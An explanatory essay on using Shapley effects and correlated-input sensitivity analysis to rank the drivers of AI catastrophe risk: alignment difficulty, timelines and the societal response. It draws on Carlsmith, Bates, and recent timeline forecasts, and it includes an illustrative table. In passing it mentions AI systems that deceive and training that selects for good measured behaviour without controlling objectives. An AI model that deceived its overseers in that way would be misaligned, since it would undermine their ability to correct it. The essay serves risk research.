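The answer depends first on what D means. It could be the intrinsic difficulty of alignment, a technical fact that would be the same whether powerful AI came in 2028 or 2060. Or it could be the difficulty that remains when such systems arrive, after whatever research has been done by then. In the equation Y = R + 2D + T, short timelines already raise the risk, and lack of research time is an obvious reason why they would. An expert who also includes lack of time in D, and therefore reports a high correlation, has counted one mechanism twice. The analyst should define D before asking about the correlation.

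Under the second definition, the argument for a positive correlation is that short timelines leave less time for progress on alignment. Carlsmith gives alignment a better chance partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress. Short timelines also reduce the time between the first alarming failures in weak systems and the arrival of strong ones, so researchers learn less from those failures.

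With the first definition, the correlation has to come from shared drivers, and automated AI research is one candidate. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, powerful AI arrives sooner and may be harder to understand, because capabilities have grown faster than experience with them. But the same automation could also help with safety work. Carlsmith expects that some AI systems may be useful for detecting deception by other systems. The sign of the correlation depends on whether automation speeds up capabilities work or alignment work more.

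Another candidate driver is the continuity of current methods. If powerful AI arrives soon, developers will probably have built it with today's methods. Carlsmith regards those methods as a source of difficulty because they select systems for good measured behaviour without directly controlling or explaining the systems' objectives. In that case, short timelines go with hard alignment. But researchers also have years of experience with current systems, and a new method that took decades to appear might make much of that experience useless. Short timelines would then go with easy alignment. Bates gives a more exotic example. If emulating human brains turned out to be the best route to advanced AI, alignment might be easy because the system would already have human values. The sign of the correlation would depend on whether emulation would take longer than the other routes.

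Competition between developers mainly connects timelines with the response. It encourages companies to move fast and penalizes those that sacrifice performance for safety. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and pressure others to follow. This is an argument for a positive correlation between T and R, which the three-factor example has so far assumed to be zero. D and R may be negatively correlated, because if alignment is hard, weak systems may fail in public, and Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to recalls, regulation or even international bans.

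Survey data do little to settle these questions. Ten of Bates's 42 respondents expected AI in 2070 or later, and Bates found no significant difference between the answers of early and late forecasters. With groups of 10 and 32, such a comparison would miss a correlation of 0.5 about three times in ten. It also compares different people, and the correlation across a panel can have the opposite sign from the correlation each member believes in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a study of 22 forecasters and AI experts chosen because they disagreed about the danger. A correlation across such a group would probably be too strong even as an estimate for forecasters in general, because few of its members hold moderate views.

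A forecaster could help determine the sign of the correlation by judging how hard alignment will be if a particular milestone comes before her median date, and again if it comes later. Until such answers exist, an analyst should compute the Shapley effects for both signs, since there are good arguments for each.

### What new timelines forecasts change

An analyst can take the distribution of T from a published forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before then. This speedup, one of the candidate shared drivers, can thus move the forecast by years.

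The forecast timelines have since shortened again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the timelines slightly. The group also became somewhat more confident in its forecasts because it had improved its model and gathered better evidence.

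Changing only the median of a forecast does not change any Shapley effect in the three-factor example, because it adds a constant to the log risk, or multiplies the risk by a constant, and neither alters the variance shares. Making the forecast narrower can change them. A target effect can change with the median alone, because the new median changes the probability of crossing a given threshold.

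Suppose new evidence bears only on timelines and halves the standard deviation of T. If the correlation between D and T was 0.5 before, it falls to 0.28, because T now varies less while most of the uncertainty about D remains. The output variance falls from 8 to 5. T's Shapley effect falls from 29.7% to 12.3%, and R's rises from 12.5% to 20%. The new evidence about T therefore moves it from second place to last.

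The drivers can weaken in the same way. If nearly everyone becomes convinced that powerful AI will come from current methods, uncertainty about the method no longer contributes to the correlation between D and T. So a correlation that experts gave a year ago may be out of date even if they have not changed their minds about how the world works.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Write the equation and define each factor so that no mechanism appears twice. Here it is Y = R + 2D + T, with D as the intrinsic difficulty of alignment. For a chain such as Carlsmith's, the log risk is the sum of the log probabilities, so the width of each distribution determines its weight. A premise that could be anywhere from 20% to 80% changes the risk by a factor of four, and one between 90% and 99% by a factor of only 1.1.
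2. Choose the output for its meaning. Y is the log risk. If a funder would change its plans only when the risk exceeded 3%, the analyst should use that threshold.
3. Draw the shared drivers, with an arrow to every factor they influence and a sign on each arrow. In the example, automated research and the continuity of current methods point to T and D, and competition points to T and R. An arrow from D to R represents public failures that lead to a stronger response.
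4. Elicit the dependence from each expert separately. Ask for the reasons and the sign before the size, and cover the pairs that the equation's author assumed to be independent. Check that the resulting correlation matrix is possible.
5. Compute the effects for several dependence assumptions, each of which represents a story that at least one expert finds credible. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, the closed formula is enough.
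6. Report the effects with a second index that fits the decision. The table uses the first-order index, which is the right one for choosing a single study.

All the correlations in the table are illustrative, like the coefficients.

| Assumption | D–T | T–R | D–R | Shapley effects of D / T / R | First-order indices of D / T / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% / 16.7% / 16.7% | 66.7% / 16.7% / 16.7% |
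| Short timelines go with hard alignment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 57.8% / 29.7% / 12.5% | 78.1% / 50.0% / 12.5% |
| Short timelines go with easy alignment | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.6% / 9.4% / 25.0% | 56.3% / 0% / 25.0% |
| Hard alignment, and competition weakens the response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 48.5% / 36.4% / 15.1% | 69.4% / 69.4% / 25.0% |
| Easy alignment, and competition weakens the response | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 53.9% / 12.2% / 33.9% | 45.0% / 5.0% / 45.0% |
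| Hard alignment, and failures strengthen the response | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 51.9% / 40.7% / 7.4% | 66.7% / 66.7% / 0% |
| One driver behind all three factors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.7% / 26.1% / 26.1% | 81.8% / 56.8% / 56.8% |

D (alignment difficulty) has the largest Shapley effect in every row, accounting for 47.7% to 66.7% of the variance. An analyst can therefore report that it ranks first among the listed factors without knowing which story is right. She cannot do the same for second place, because T ranks above R in three rows, below it in two, and level with it in two. T's effect ranges from 9.4% to 40.7%.

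The first-order indices qualify even the first result. D ties with T in two rows and with R in one, so in those rows settling timelines or the response could remove as much variance as settling alignment difficulty. In the row where failures strengthen the response, R alone explains none of the variance, because learning that the response is weak also suggests that alignment is easy, and the two effects on the best guess of Y cancel exactly.

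D can also lose first place, in cases the table does not cover. As long as R is independent, D ranks first at any correlation with T above about −0.90. But T has the larger Shapley effect, 47.7% to D's 42.4%, if short timelines go with both hard alignment and a weak response (each at a correlation of 0.45) and hard alignment goes with a strong response (at −0.45). There is a credible argument for each of the three correlations, but the combination is close to impossible, because at ±0.5 any two of the factors would determine the third exactly. An expert who saw what the combination implies might reject it. At ±0.4, D is still ahead, by 47.1% to 42.9%. An analyst who tested only the correlation between D and T would miss this exception.

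### Beliefs, missing factors and control

Shapley effects reflect the uncertainty of whoever supplied the input distributions, so the same equation can produce different rankings of its inputs when the distributions come from different sources. Murray and colleagues compared nine human experts with experts simulated by a language model, which they assigned five different professional roles. For the probabilities in the ransomware model, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated answers were up to 70% lower and varied less between experts than the human answers did. Human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. An analyst who replaced the human panel with the simulated one could therefore attribute a much smaller share of the variance to the quantities without any new evidence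 about cyberattacks.

A narrow distribution may also reflect overconfidence. A factor receives a small effect if the experts are sure about it, whether or not they have good reason to be. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average also gave wider intervals, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their intervals. The analyst should widen a factor's distribution and compute the effects again before concluding that the factor hardly matters.

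Shapley effects give no share to a factor missing from the equation and divide the remaining variance among the listed factors. Carlsmith says that an AI catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the chain gives a lower bound. Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders would use AI in response to attackers. In the three-factor example at a correlation of 0.5, an omitted independent factor with a coefficient of 2 would account for a third of the variance, and D's effect would fall from 57.8% to 38.5%. With a coefficient above about 2.15, the omitted factor would rank first.

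Shapley effects also don't show which factors anyone can change. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a 10% risk that comes about in two steps. The first step might set the risk at 1% or 19% with equal probability, or it might set it at 99.1% with 10% probability and at 0.1% otherwise. The overall risk is the same, but in the second case the outcome depends almost entirely on the first step. Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on which step it can affect, and the distribution of the risk doesn't show that.

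In the three-factor example, D is the intrinsic difficulty of alignment, so researchers can learn its value but no policy can lower it. Governments can change R, whose Shapley effect is only 12.5% at a correlation of 0.5. If they strengthened the response by one standard deviation and left D and T unchanged, the log risk would fall by 1 and the risk by 63%, however small R's share of the variance was.
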